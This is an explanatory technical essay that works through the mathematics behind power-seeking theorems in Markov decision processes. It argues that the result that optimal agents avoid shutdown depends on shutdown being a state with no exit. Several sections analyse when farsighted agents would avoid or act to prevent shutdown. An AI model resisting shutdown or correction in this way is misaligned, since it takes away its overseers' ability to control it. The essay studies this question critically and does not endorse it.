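# Irreversibility as the precondition for farsighted power-seeking results in Markov decision processes

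## Markov decision processes, long-run reward and the power-seeking theorems

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent acting step by step in a world where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. It is the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from numerical rewards. In work on AI safety, Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had proposed that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their final goals, because power helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned a version of this idea into theorems about MDPs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises their model and notes that most later theorems on the subject build on it.

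The best-known consequence concerns shutdown. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) responds to the common suggestion that people could simply turn off a misbehaving system. He argues that the vast majority of objectives give a higher score to plans that avoid shutdown. In the model behind this argument, an agent that shuts down never comes back. If its operators could always restart it, an agent turned off for a day would lose only that day, which is close to nothing when the distant future counts nearly as much as tomorrow. How much of Turner's conclusion depends on shutdown being permanent is a mathematical question, and answering it requires a few definitions.

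### States, actions and policies

An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects R(s) for every step it spends in state s. Turner and colleagues keep the reward function separate so that they can vary the goal while holding the world fixed. A goal here is a list of numbers, one per state, which restricts the goals that can be represented. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists this restriction among the limits of the power-seeking theorems, which assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards earned separately at each moment. For example, a goal about the order of events fits only if the states record that order.

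Everything that follows uses a small example with four rooms, A, B, C and O. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move to any other room, and moves never fail. In version one, this holds for all four rooms. In version two, O has no exit, so an agent that enters it stays there forever. O can be read as "off" and the other rooms as different ways of being on, but the calculations don't depend on these labels.

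A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state. With four rooms and four possible moves from each, there are 4⁴ = 256 stationary policies. Considering only these policies does not lower the best achievable reward, since every reward function on a finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that is stationary.

A state is a 1-cycle if some action keeps the agent there with certainty, and it is a terminal state if every action does. All four rooms are 1-cycles in both versions because the agent can always choose to stay, but O is terminal only in version two. Thorstad uses "1-cycle" for a state that can lead only to itself, which Turner and colleagues call terminal. The distinction matters here because the agent can leave a 1-cycle unless it is also terminal.

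In the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent in a terminal state keeps collecting that state's reward at every later step, so O can be the best place to be. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) also represents shutdown as a terminal state, but in its calculation the agent collects the reward only once. When rewards are non-negative, that convention alone puts shutdown at a disadvantage for a patient agent. The four-room example avoids this disadvantage by following Turner and colleagues, so the missing exit is the only difference between O and the other rooms.

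### Discounting and the long run

An agent that will act forever needs some way of adding up infinitely many rewards. The usual device is a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, by which each further step reduces the weight of reward. The value of a policy is then the expected sum

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through. A farsighted agent has γ close to 1.

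This sum can be split into the agent's behavior and the rewards. The visit distribution of a policy lists, for each state, the discounted number of steps the policy spends there. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value. In version one, the policy "go to B and stay", starting from O, spends one step in O, with weight 1, and every later step in B, with total weight γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the entries are 1 for O and 9 for B. At γ = 0.99 they are 1 and 99. The entries always sum to 1/(1−γ), so their total grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while O's share of it falls towards zero, from a tenth at γ = 0.9 to a hundredth at γ = 0.99.

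Multiplying the visit distribution by (1−γ) makes its entries sum to 1, so each entry is a state's share of the discounted visits. As γ approaches 1, these shares converge to the policy's recurrent state distribution (RSD) from that starting state, which is the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state. The policy "go to B and stay" has an RSD of 1 on B, and a policy that alternates between A and B has an RSD of one half on each. An initial detour of any finite length doesn't affect the RSD.

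The optimal average reward of a state, also called the "gain", is the highest reward per step that the agent can sustain forever from there. It equals the largest average reward of any RSD available from that state. A policy is average-optimal if it attains the optimal average reward from every state.

In version one, the agent can choose from fifteen RSDs in any room, one for each non-empty set of rooms it might cycle through with equal shares of time. In version two, it has eight from A, B or C, of which seven stay among those rooms and one ends in O. From O it has only one. An optimal agent can ignore the RSDs that cycle through several rooms, because staying in the best of those rooms earns at least their average reward. Suppose the rewards are 0.2 in A, 0.9 in B, 0.4 in C and 0.6 in O. In version one, the optimal average reward is 0.9 from every room. In version two, it is 0.9 from A,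 B and C, and 0.6 from O.

Average reward is a crude criterion and can produce odd results. In an interview with Turner on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, the host, Daniel Filan, supposed that every game of Pac-Man ends on the same "game over" screen. Turner agreed that average-optimal policies would then have no particular tendency to keep Pac-Man alive, since only the final state counts. That tendency requires a variety of final screens, which the paper provides by having each screen show the game's final configuration. When Filan remarked that perfectly farsighted agents seemed a bad model of smart ones in the single-screen case, Turner accepted the point and suggested looking instead at agents with γ very high but below 1. This matters because the strongest of the theorems are about average reward.

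### POWER

To measure power, Turner and colleagues start from the idea that it is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a single reward function R, the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s, so it measures how well the agent can do under R. Averaging this value over many reward functions measures how well placed the agent is to achieve goals in general.

The plain average has two faults. It includes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, over which the agent has no control, and it typically blows up as γ approaches 1. The definition of POWER repairs both:

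POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the first term of the discounted sum. The remaining weights, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards under the best policy, on the same scale as the reward for a single step. As γ approaches 1, it converges to the optimal average reward, averaged over reward functions.

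For the four rooms, let each room's reward be an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. In version one the best plan from any room is to go straight to the room with the highest reward, or stay if the agent is already there. Call that highest reward M. Then V*(s, γ) − R(s) is M × γ/(1−γ), the scaling factor cancels, and POWER is simply the expected value of M. The probability that all four draws fall below x is x⁴, which gives an expected maximum of 4/5. (For n draws it is n/(n+1).)

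In version two, the agent can still reach any of the four rooms from A, B or C in one step and stay there. From O it can reach only O, so its future reward per step is R(O), a single uniform draw with mean 1/2.

| Room | POWER in version one (O has an exit) | POWER in version two (O is terminal) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| O | 4/5 | 1/2 |

Being next to the trap O does not lower room A's POWER. POWER assumes the best policy for each reward function, and that policy leads into O only when entering O gives the most reward in the long run.

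These values hold at every discount rate because every room is one step away and the agent can stay in each. In general, POWER can depend on the discount rate γ. Turner and colleagues give an example with a state where the agent can stay, next to one that it can visit but must leave at once. With uniform rewards, the POWER of the first state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent to 7/12 for a perfectly farsighted one, because when the neighbouring state has the greater reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

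An action is more POWER-seeking than another when it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. In version two, moving from A to O is less POWER-seeking than staying in A. In version one, no move is more POWER-seeking than any other.

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment, again with independent uniform rewards, where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a person who can teleport to every place on Earth but one, and who could spend an extra step on an upgrade that adds the missing place. The upgrade increases the person's power a little, but for most destinations it wastes a step. Any claim that optimal agents usually seek POWER therefore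 needs proof, and whether it holds depends on how the states connect.

### "Most reward functions" and what the theorems claim

The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, in a special sense. A permutation of a reward function reassigns its rewards among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the claim as oppose it.

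The rewards 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6 can be arranged over the four rooms in 24 ways. The 0.9 falls on A, B or C in 18 of them and on O in the other 6. In this sense, the best room is not O for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues apply the same count to whole distributions of reward functions. When rewards are independent draws from one distribution, as in the four rooms, swapping the states does not change the distribution. The count then reduces to an ordinary comparison, so the 1/2 and the 4/5 in the table can be compared directly.

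The count gives every permutation the same weight, though nobody claims that real goals arise that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad objects more strongly that an agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them, so counting rearrangements does not directly predict what that agent will do. This is a fair objection to using the theorems to draw conclusions about actual machines, but it does not refute the theorems. It also applies equally whether or not the agent can be restarted after shutdown, so it cannot settle the question about restarts.

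The paper claims that, for most reward functions, a farsighted agent that maximises average reward ends up in the part of the environment with the larger set of long-run outcomes, provided the sets of outcomes are suitably similar in structure, and tends not to end up in any given 1-cycle. If shutdown is a terminal state and the agent can settle elsewhere, average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown. Some of the paper's results hold at every discount rate, but they require one part of the environment to contain an exact copy of another, a condition that Turner himself called delicate on AXRP. The results about average reward apply much more widely because they need similarity only among the long-run outcomes, but they assume γ = 1. Turner and colleagues show that an action which strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave to future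 work whether the results about optimal policies also extend to discount rates near 1. All of these results concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs, and Turner and colleagues caution that they do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

In the four-room example, the tendency to settle somewhere other than O is equally strong with or without an exit, because O has the highest reward in one draw out of four either way.

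## Communicating, weakly communicating and multichain processes

With the example rewards, the exit does raise the optimal average reward starting in O from 0.6 to 0.9, the level of every other room. An MDP is weakly communicating exactly when, for every choice of rewards, the optimal average reward is the same from every starting state. In such an MDP, no single step can lower what a perfectly farsighted agent achieves in the long run. The proof of the equivalence is short, but it depends on distinguishing what a single policy can reach from what some policy or other can reach.

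### Every policy and some policy

A fixed stationary policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. Each state is either recurrent, meaning it belongs to a recurrent class, or transient, meaning the process eventually leaves it for good. A finite chain always has at least one recurrent class.

In version one of the four rooms, an agent that follows "always stay" from A never sees B. That is a fact about this policy only, since another policy takes the agent from A to B in one step. The standard classification of MDPs, in Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994), uses both sorts of fact. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, review it in detail. An MDP is

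- recurrent if, under every stationary policy, all the states together form one recurrent class;
- unichain if every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states besides;
- communicating if, for every pair of states, some stationary policy leads from one to the other with positive probability;
- weakly communicating if it has a closed set of states (one that no action leaves) in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and every state outside the set is transient under every policy;
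- multichain if at least one stationary policy has two or more recurrent classes.

The communicating condition requires only that some policy can reach each state from any other, and that policy can differ for each pair of states. The recurrent and unichain conditions must hold for every policy, including absurd ones. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, stress this difference and call the unichain condition too stringent.

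The following graphs show how the classes combine when all moves succeed. "A → A or B" means that the agent in A can stay there or move to B.

| Possible moves | Recurrent classes | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| A → B; B → A | unichain, and also recurrent | communicating |
| A → A or B; B → A | unichain | communicating |
| A → O; O → O | unichain | weakly communicating only |
| A → A or B; B → A or B | multichain | communicating |
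| H → A or B; A → A or B; B → A or B | multichain | weakly communicating only |
| A → A or O; O → O | multichain | not weakly communicating |

In the graph with moves A → O and O → O, the step from A to O is irreversible, but the agent cannot avoid it. Both states lead to the same long-run outcome, so the graph is weakly communicating. The last graph adds only the option of staying in A. The agent can now stay in A forever or leave it permanently, and the starting state can matter.

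*On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) describes a simple test for whether an MDP is communicating. The test uses a policy that chooses at random in every state, giving each available action some positive probability. The MDP is communicating exactly when this policy has a single recurrent class and no transient states.

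In a weakly communicating MDP, the states outside the closed communicating set must be transient under every policy, so checking the random policy is not enough. In version two of the four rooms, the random agent eventually enters O and stays there, so O is its only recurrent class. Version two is still not weakly communicating, because an agent that always chooses to stay in A never leaves, which means A is not transient under every policy.

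### Why multichain is not the opposite of communicating

The two-state graph in which the agent can stay or switch is communicating, because one switch takes the agent from either state to the other. It is also multichain, because A and B are separate recurrent classes under the policy "always stay".

Suppose A gives a reward of 0.3 per step and B gives 0.8. "Always stay" has two recurrent classes, so its average reward depends on the starting state, at 0.3 from A and 0.8 from B. But an agent in A can switch once and then stay in B, so the optimal average reward is 0.8 from both states.

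Even an optimal policy can have two recurrent classes. Wan and colleagues give a two-state example in which staying in either state gives a reward of 1 and switching gives 0. "Always stay" is optimal and has two recurrent classes, yet the optimal average reward is 1 from both states. They say such cases are common in practice because several separate routines are equally good, and moving back and forth between them forever would lose too much reward.

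Multichain structure is easy to create. When moves never fail, an MDP is unichain only if every two cycles in its graph share a state. As Arora and colleagues point out, two different states in which the agent can stay are therefore enough to make it multichain. Both versions of the four rooms meet this condition, and the policy "always stay" has four recurrent classes in each, so the multichain label does not distinguish the version with the missing exit from the other.

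Some of the confusion comes from the literature, which uses "multichain" in at least three ways. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish the strict definition above from a loose one that covers any MDP. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) follows the loose usage and treats multichain MDPs as the class that contains all the others. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2017) reserves the word for MDPs that are not weakly communicating. Version one is multichain under the strict definition but not under this last one. Whether it is correct to say that power-seeking results need a "multichain" environment therefore depends on which definition the writer is using.

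### The exact boundary

An MDP is weakly communicating if and only if, for every reward function, the optimal average reward is the same at every state. *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* (Tsitsiklis, 2007) proves a slightly stronger version, stated for costs instead of rewards.

Suppose the MDP is weakly communicating, and let C be its closed set. Fix any reward function, and let s* be a state in C with the highest optimal average reward, g. An agent that starts elsewhere in C can act at random until it reaches s*. If the MDP has n states, then for some p > 0, the agent has at least probability p of reaching s* within the next n steps from anywhere in C. The probability that it has not reached s* after kn steps is therefore at most (1−p)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so the agent reaches s* with probability 1. From there, it follows the best policy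 and averages g, because a finite delay does not affect the long-run average.

An agent that starts outside C eventually enters C, whatever it does, and can then proceed in the same way. It cannot average more than g, since it spends all but a finite time in C. The optimal average reward is therefore g at every state. The agent changes its behavior when it reaches s*, so its policy is not stationary. But some stationary policy does equally well, because every finite MDP has an optimal stationary policy.

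The converse needs the concept of an end component, which comes from the automatic verification of probabilistic systems. An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available there. These actions never lead out of the set, and they are enough to take the agent from any state in it to any other. A maximal end component is one not contained in a larger one. If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, as *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) notes, so no state belongs to two maximal end components. Version one has a single maximal end component, which contains all four rooms. Version two has two, {A, B, C} and {O}.

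Now suppose that the MDP is not weakly communicating. Any finite graph of moves contains a set of mutually reachable states that no action leaves. Let B be one such set, which is a maximal end component. If every state outside B were transient under every policy, the MDP would be weakly communicating. So some policy has a recurrent class outside B, and that class lies inside another maximal end component, M. Let the reward be 1 in every state of M and 0 elsewhere. An agent that starts in M can stay there and average 1, while an agent that starts in B can never leave and so averages 0. The optimal average reward therefore depends on the starting state, which completes the proof.

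The optimal average reward depends on the starting room only if there is a room from which the agent cannot reach the rewarded component. In version two, a reward of 1 in O and 0 elsewhere gives an optimal average reward of 1 from every room, because an agent in A, B or C can walk into O. A reward of 1 in A, B and C and 0 in O gives 1 from those three rooms but 0 from O, because the agent cannot get back to them.

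Tsitsiklis shows that reward functions that produce a difference are not rare. In his proof, all the rewards can change slightly and the optimal averages from the two starting points will still differ, so the reward functions with unequal optimal averages fill a region of positive volume. For version two with independent uniform rewards, the optimal average reward differs between rooms whenever O is not the best room, which happens with probability 3/4.

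The optimal average reward can also be the same at every state of an MDP that is not weakly communicating, for instance when two disconnected parts of an environment happen to have equally good best states. Tsitsiklis argues that detecting such a coincidence requires solving for the optimum in each part. Weak communication is therefore as general as a condition on the graph alone can be. POWER at γ = 1 is an average of optimal average rewards, so it is also the same at every state of a weakly communicating MDP.

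The proof also shows why every unichain graph in the table is weakly communicating. An MDP that is not weakly communicating has at least two maximal end components, so a policy that stays in whichever one it enters has at least two recurrent classes. A weakly communicating MDP has exactly one maximal end component, its closed set. It always has an average-optimal policy with a single recurrent class, as *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024) notes. In other MDPs, every average-optimal policy may have several. This happens in version two when room B has the highest reward. An optimal agent that starts in A, B or C must settle in B, while one that starts in O can only remain there.

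### Finding the irreversible steps

Maximal end components also show which actions the agent may be unable to undo. The agent can return with certainty after an action that belongs to a component, but an action that leads out of the component carries some risk of never returning, whatever the agent does next. If the agent could guarantee its return, adding the action and the states along the way back would give a larger end component, so the original would not be maximal.

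Consider an environment with eight states, where only the move from state 7 involves chance.

| State | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | to 2, or to 5 |
| 2 | to 3 |
| 3 | to 2, or to 4 |
| 4 | to 2, or to 7 |
| 5 | stay, or to 6 |
| 6 | to 5, or to 2 |
| 7 | a coin toss: to 4 on heads, to 8 on tails |
| 8 | stay |

The first step in finding the components is to group states that can reach each other by following the arrows. Computer scientists call these groups strongly connected components. Here they are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 7}, {5, 6} and {8}. State 7 is in the large group because a path leads from 4 to 7 and, if the coin lands heads, back to 4.

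Next, the procedure deletes every action that might lead out of its group. This removes both moves from 1, the move from 6 to 2, and the coin toss at 7, which might lead to 8. States 1 and 7 now have no actions left, so the procedure deletes them too, along with the move from 4 to 7, which would lead to a deleted state. It then groups the remaining states again and repeats these steps until there is nothing more to delete. In this example the second round changes nothing, and the maximal end components are {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} and {8}.

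Contracting each component to a single point, while keeping the deleted moves and the states that belong to no component, gives a smaller graph. Ashok and colleagues call it the MEC quotient, after the initials of "maximal end component", and trace it to work by Luca de Alfaro in 1997. They also use a formula that reduces the whole long-run problem to this graph. Write v(M) for the best average reward that the agent can earn while remaining in component M, which does not depend on where in M it starts. The optimal average reward from a state s is then

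max over policies of Σ P(the agent eventually remains in M forever) × v(M)

where the sum runs over all the maximal end components. The agent's long-run problem is thus a choice of where to end up, limited by the probabilities of getting there. The next table lists the moves in the contracted graph and the optimal average reward from each point when one component pays 1 and everything else pays 0.

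| Point | Moves out | {5, 6} pays | {2, 3, 4} pays | {8} pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to {5, 6}, or to {2, 3, 4} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {5, 6} | to {2, 3, 4} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2, 3, 4} | to 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | to {2, 3, 4} or {8}, with equal chances | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| {8} | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the reward is in {8}, every starting point is equally good, even though the environment has many irreversible steps. An agent in {2, 3, 4} can go to 7 and toss the coin, returning to 7 after each heads, and it is certain to reach 8 eventually. When the reward is in either of the other components, the starting point matters.

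The contracted graph also shows which long-run outcomes each one-way move rules out. The moves from 6 to 2 and from 1 to 2 both rule out {5, 6}. The move from 1 to 5 is just as irreversible, since nothing leads back to 1, but it rules out no long-run outcome, because the agent could not have remained in 1 and every other component is still available from 5. One can find what an irreversible move rules out by comparing the components that the agent can secure before and after it.

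Ashok and colleagues warn that chance moves can produce cycles in the contracted graph. Here an arrow leads from {2, 3, 4} to 7 and another leads back. But an agent that steps to 7 loses {2, 3, 4} for good half the time, so the path back does not mean that it can reliably undo the step. If all moves are certain, no such cycle can occur.

The word "reachable" needs the same care. Wan and colleagues require only a positive probability of getting from one state to another, while *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) requires probability 1. Both versions give the same definition of a communicating MDP, because an agent that acts at random in such an MDP eventually reaches every state. In other MDPs, they can disagree about whether one state is reachable from another, as with states 7 and 4.

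In a graph with n points and m arrows, where chance events are drawn as separate points, finding the strongly connected components takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The procedure above needs at most about n rounds, so its running time is at worst proportional to n × m. Krishnendu Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger improved this in 2014 to the smaller of n² and m^1.5, up to a constant factor. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) cites their bound as the best then known. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) gives a randomised algorithm whose expected time is proportional to m, apart from logarithmic factors.

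Testing whether an MDP is multichain in the strict sense is much harder. Lodewijk Kallenberg asked in 2002 whether an algorithm could do it in polynomial time. Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. He translates a standard logic puzzle into an MDP in which choosing a policy sets variables to true or false. The MDP has a policy with two recurrent classes exactly when some setting solves the puzzle. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and in the worst case no known method is fundamentally faster than searching through them.

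## Entering a state and ending up in it

In a communicating MDP, every state has the same POWER at γ = 1, so no single step lowers the long-run average reward a perfectly farsighted agent can get. The agent still has to settle somewhere, and the theorems about where agents settle still hold. The result most directly relevant to shutdown is that average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given 1-cycle (Corollary 6.14 in the later versions of the paper by Turner and colleagues).

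### Why the corollary needs no irreversibility

Suppose an agent in state s can reach either of two 1-cycles, x and y, with certainty and stay there. By the corollary, for most reward functions, some long-run outcome other than staying in x forever is at least as likely to be optimal as staying in x.

The proof swaps the rewards of x and y. If staying in x is the only optimal outcome for a reward function, then x has a higher reward than y. After the swap, y has the higher reward, so staying in x can no longer be optimal. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so the permutations that favour x can never outnumber those that favour something else.

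With only two 1-cycles and no other outcomes, the result may be a tie, which makes "tend not to" a very weak claim. A third 1-cycle, z, breaks the tie. If one state has reward 1 and all others have 0, putting the 1 on x favours ending up in x, but putting it on y or z favours ending up elsewhere. For rewards drawn independently from one continuous distribution, an agent that can reach n 1-cycles settles in a particular one with probability at most 1/n, because that state must have the highest of the n rewards.

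The proof relies on the agent being able to get from s to x and from s to y, but not on what it can do once it is in x. In the four-room example, the agent settles outside O for 3/4 of reward draws in both versions, except when it starts in O in version two. The corollary doesn't apply in that case, because the agent can only stay in O and there is no other long-run outcome to compare. Giving O an exit therefore makes the corollary apply from more starting points.

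The corollary also holds for *any* given 1-cycle. An agent in version one settles outside A for 3/4 of draws, and the same is true of B and C. If the figure for O were evidence that agents avoid being off, the figures for A, B and C would be evidence that they avoid each of the ordinary rooms.

### The robot in the middle of the room

Turner and colleagues note this limit when they discuss how to apply the theorems. A robot that idles in the middle of a room is in a 1-cycle. The corollary implies that average-optimal robots tend not to idle on that spot, but not that they tend to avoid it, since a robot may well roll over it while crossing the room.

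A robot starts on the left of a corridor with three positions, left, middle and right. At each step it can stay where it is or move to the next position, and the three rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. If γ is very close to 1, the robot ends up in each position for a third of the draws. It has to go through the middle to reach the right, so it tends to visit the middle (2/3 of draws) but tends not to end up there (1/3 of draws).

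### The extra step for terminal states

To get from "tends not to end up there" to "tends not to go there", Turner and colleagues add an argument about terminal states. Its steps are:

1. From its present state, the agent can reach a terminal state x, and it can also reach some other 1-cycle. It can do each with certainty.
2. By the corollary, for most reward functions an average-optimal agent ends up somewhere other than x.
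3. A terminal state leads to no other 1-cycle.
4. An agent that is going to end up elsewhere must therefore never enter x.
5. The MDP represents shutdown as a terminal state, so average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

The claim that x leads nowhere else is the only one that mentions irreversibility, and the conclusion about entering x depends on it. In version one of the four rooms, the agent can reach O and three other 1-cycles, and for most reward functions it ends up in one of the others. This doesn't show that the agent avoids entering O, because it can pass through O on its way to B. Whether an actual shutdown leaves a machine in a terminal state is an empirical question that can't be settled by the corollary.

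Even with a terminal state, the inference from ending up elsewhere to never entering is certain to hold only when transitions are deterministic. Suppose that an agent can go to O or to A, both terminal, or choose one of ten coin tosses. Each toss leads to O on tails and to its own terminal room on heads. All twelve final rooms have independent uniform rewards. Going straight to O is optimal only when O has the highest reward of the twelve, which happens in 1/12 of draws, so the corollary holds by a wide margin. But a coin toss is optimal in 5/8 of draws, because the best of the ten rooms is usually good enough to justify a 50% risk of ending up in O. Under the corollary, such a toss counts as ending up somewhere other than "O for certain", even though the agent has a 50% chance of staying in O forever. The agent is certain to avoid O only when A is the best choice, in 7/24 of draws. The argument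 needs long-run outcomes that give the terminal state no weight. In a deterministic environment, every outcome except the terminal state itself meets that condition.

Summaries of the result often omit the premise about terminal states. The abstract of Turner's dissertation omits it, and an earlier version of the paper from 2020 claimed that the tendency to avoid shutdown holds in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state. That claim follows from the theorems about average reward only if "shutdown" means a state without an exit.

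### Eleven squares and the figure 10/11

The 2020 versions of the paper contain an example that shows how much the missing exit contributes. Turner and colleagues use an 11-square grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent can stay in any square. It starts in square s₁ and earns a reward for reaching s₃, while s₂ represents shutdown.

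The best policy for this reward avoids s₂, but under some other reward functions going to s₂ is best. A sceptic could therefore call any general tendency subjective. The paper answers this objection by counting reward functions. If the squares' rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each square is equally likely to have the highest reward. A farsighted agent settles in the square with the highest reward, so for 10/11 of reward functions it settles somewhere other than s₂. This fraction rises towards 1 with more final states, and would be 99/100 for a grid of 100 such squares.

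Turner and colleagues state the figure for Blackwell-optimal policies, which remain optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1. Every such policy is average-optimal, and when several plans have the same long-run average reward, it chooses the one that collects more reward along the way.

They describe 10/11 as the share of reward functions whose optimal policies *avoid* s₂. This is correct when s₂ is terminal, because an agent that enters s₂ cannot leave it, so ending up elsewhere means never entering s₂.

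The textbook's grid has three rows of four squares, with one interior square blocked. The start is the bottom left corner, the goal (s₃) is the top right corner, and the bad square (s₂) is directly below the goal. Four shortest routes lead from start to goal, each five moves long, and two of them pass through s₂. Those two routes end at s₂ while it is terminal, but if s₂ has an exit to the squares next to it, all four routes reach s₃ and have the same average reward.

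The agent still settles outside s₂ for 10/11 of reward functions, since the exit doesn't change which square has the highest reward. But this fraction no longer measures avoidance, because a policy can pass through s₂ on the way to the goal and still be average-optimal.

For an agent with γ slightly below 1, the route does matter, but only because it affects the rewards collected in a few steps. The reward of s₂ counts the same way as the reward of any other square on the route. If s₃ has a reward of 0.9, s₂ has 0.6 and every other square has 0.4, the best route goes through s₂.

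Turner and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion about resistance from the same example. If the agent will be forced into s₂ unless it takes preventive action, then prevention is Blackwell-optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however complex the preventive action is. The four-room example shows why this conclusion too depends on the missing exit. The rewards are again 0.2 in A, 0.9 in B, 0.4 in C and 0.6 in O. The agent is in B and can avoid being pushed into O only by spending the next 100 steps in C.

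In version two, the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.3 per step forever, while prevention reduces it by 0.5 per step for 100 steps. Prevention is the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.991. If prevention took 10,000 steps, γ would have to be closer to 1. The complexity of prevention doesn't matter in the sense that, for any finite number of steps, some γ below 1 is high enough to make prevention the better choice.

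In version one, an agent pushed into O returns to B on the next step, so it loses 0.3 only once. Even a single step of prevention in C would lose it 0.5, so no discount rate makes the 100 steps of prevention worthwhile, at least if the push happens only once.

### Staying once and staying forever

In version one, all four rooms have the same POWER and every move is reversible. Yet for an agent in O, going to A is average-optimal for 3/4 of reward draws, while staying is average-optimal for 1/4. This seems to give farsighted agents a reason to leave O, contrary to the argument so far.

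The difference arises because Turner and colleagues call an action optimal in a state if some optimal policy takes it there, and they consider only stationary policies. A stationary policy that stays in O once stays there forever, so "stay" is average-optimal only when O is the best room. A policy that goes from O to A can then remain in A or continue to B or C, so it can reach the best room unless that room is O. Several actions can be optimal for the same rewards, so these fractions can add up to more than 1.

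Room A has the same imbalance. Staying there is average-optimal for 1/4 of draws, and each move out is average-optimal for 3/4. The imbalance therefore appears wherever a stationary policy must choose between staying in one room forever and keeping three others within reach, not only at O.

To separate this commitment from irreversibility in the environment, consider a single deviation. The agent takes some action once and afterwards does whatever is best, including choosing differently if it comes back to the same room. Write g(s) for the optimal average reward from state s. After taking action a in state s, the best average that the agent can still obtain is

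Σ P(s′ | s, a) × g(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In a communicating MDP, g has the same value everywhere, so the sum has that value too, whatever the action. A single step can lower the long-run average only if it may lead to a state where g is lower.

The table compares the two ways of counting for an agent in A. The "as a rule" columns give the share of reward draws for which some average-optimal stationary policy takes the action. The "once" columns give the share for which taking the action a single time leaves the best achievable average unchanged.

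| Action in A | As a rule, version one | As a rule, version two | Once, version one | Once, version two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to B | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to C | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to O | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

Under "once", the only entry below 1 is for entering O when O has no exit. Under "as a rule", staying in A scores as low as entering O without an exit, although an agent that stays in A for one more step has given up nothing. Under both ways of counting, adding an exit still raises the share for going to O until it equals the share for going to B.

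Restricting policies to stationary ones does not change optimal values or, therefore, POWER. It does affect how often a given action is optimal, because that depends on what else the policy has to do later.

A modeller can remove the commitment without changing what the agent can do. The modeller splits O into two states, "first day in O" and "later days in O", with the same moves out of each, so that staying on the first day leads to the second state. A stationary policy can now stay on the first day and leave on the second. If the agent starts in "first day in O" and any later return to O leads to "later days in O", then every action on the first day, including staying, is average-optimal for every reward draw. If operators keep the agent off for one extra day, its long-run average reward does not fall, and an agent that lets them do this is still average-optimal.

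When γ is below 1, the ties disappear because any delay in reaching the best room lowers the discounted return. From A, the agent goes directly to the room with the highest reward, which is O in 1/4 of draws in both versions. No room in this layout lies on the way to another, so an observer who watched only optimal agents leaving A could not tell whether O has an exit.

An exit from O limits how much reward an agent loses by a wrong step. With the example rewards and γ = 0.99, an agent that goes from A to O instead of B loses about 0.3 in total discounted reward if it can leave O and then corrects itself, and about 29.7 if it cannot leave. As γ approaches 1, the loss with an exit stays near 0.3, while the loss without one grows without limit.

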